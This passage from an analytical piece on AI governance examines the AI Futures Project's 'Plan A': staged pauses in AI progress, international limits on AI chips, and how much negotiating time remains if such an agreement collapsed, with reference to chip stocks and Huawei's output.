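Plan A also moves in steps. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that AI would improve throughout the 2030s, with pauses at important points, and that countries might limit economic growth to one doubling a year. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of his plan puts the main pause in the mid-2030s, when AI outperforms top human experts. But a critic objected that the AI Futures Project's plan explains in detail how countries could destroy each other's compute and says almost nothing about how they would make decisions. A chip limit would also need a procedure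 for making decisions, because a country that was behind might want more chips long before the leader agreed that they were safe.

If the agreement collapsed suddenly, its schedule for lifting the limit would end with it, and the only remaining limit would be the physical shortage of chips and factories. If chip production had been halted, governments would still have some time to negotiate while chipmakers restarted, unless someone had stored large numbers of finished chips. They would have more time if every country still needed foreign machines, memory or factories to make AI chips. China's separate supply chain weakens that protection, although at its 2025 rate of output Huawei would add only about 1 percent a year to a stock of 50 million chips.

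Davidson sees the possibility of collapse as a reason to begin with scarce chips. If the limit on hardware proves to be a mistake, governments can let companies build more, though this takes time. If governments allow a huge buildup and later find they can't control it, they have to destroy data centers and factories that people depend on.

Waiting also carries political risk. According to thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the AI Futures Project rejects a complete shutdown of AI development partly because it expects such an agreement to become unstable over time. It wants AI to keep advancing so that people see benefits from the deal. A chip limit that still let AI improve might face less pressure than a shutdown, but the pressure would grow as old chips failed and services became scarcer. Governments could relieve some of this pressure by letting factories replace broken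 chips, which would also make the rebound smaller if the agreement later collapsed.
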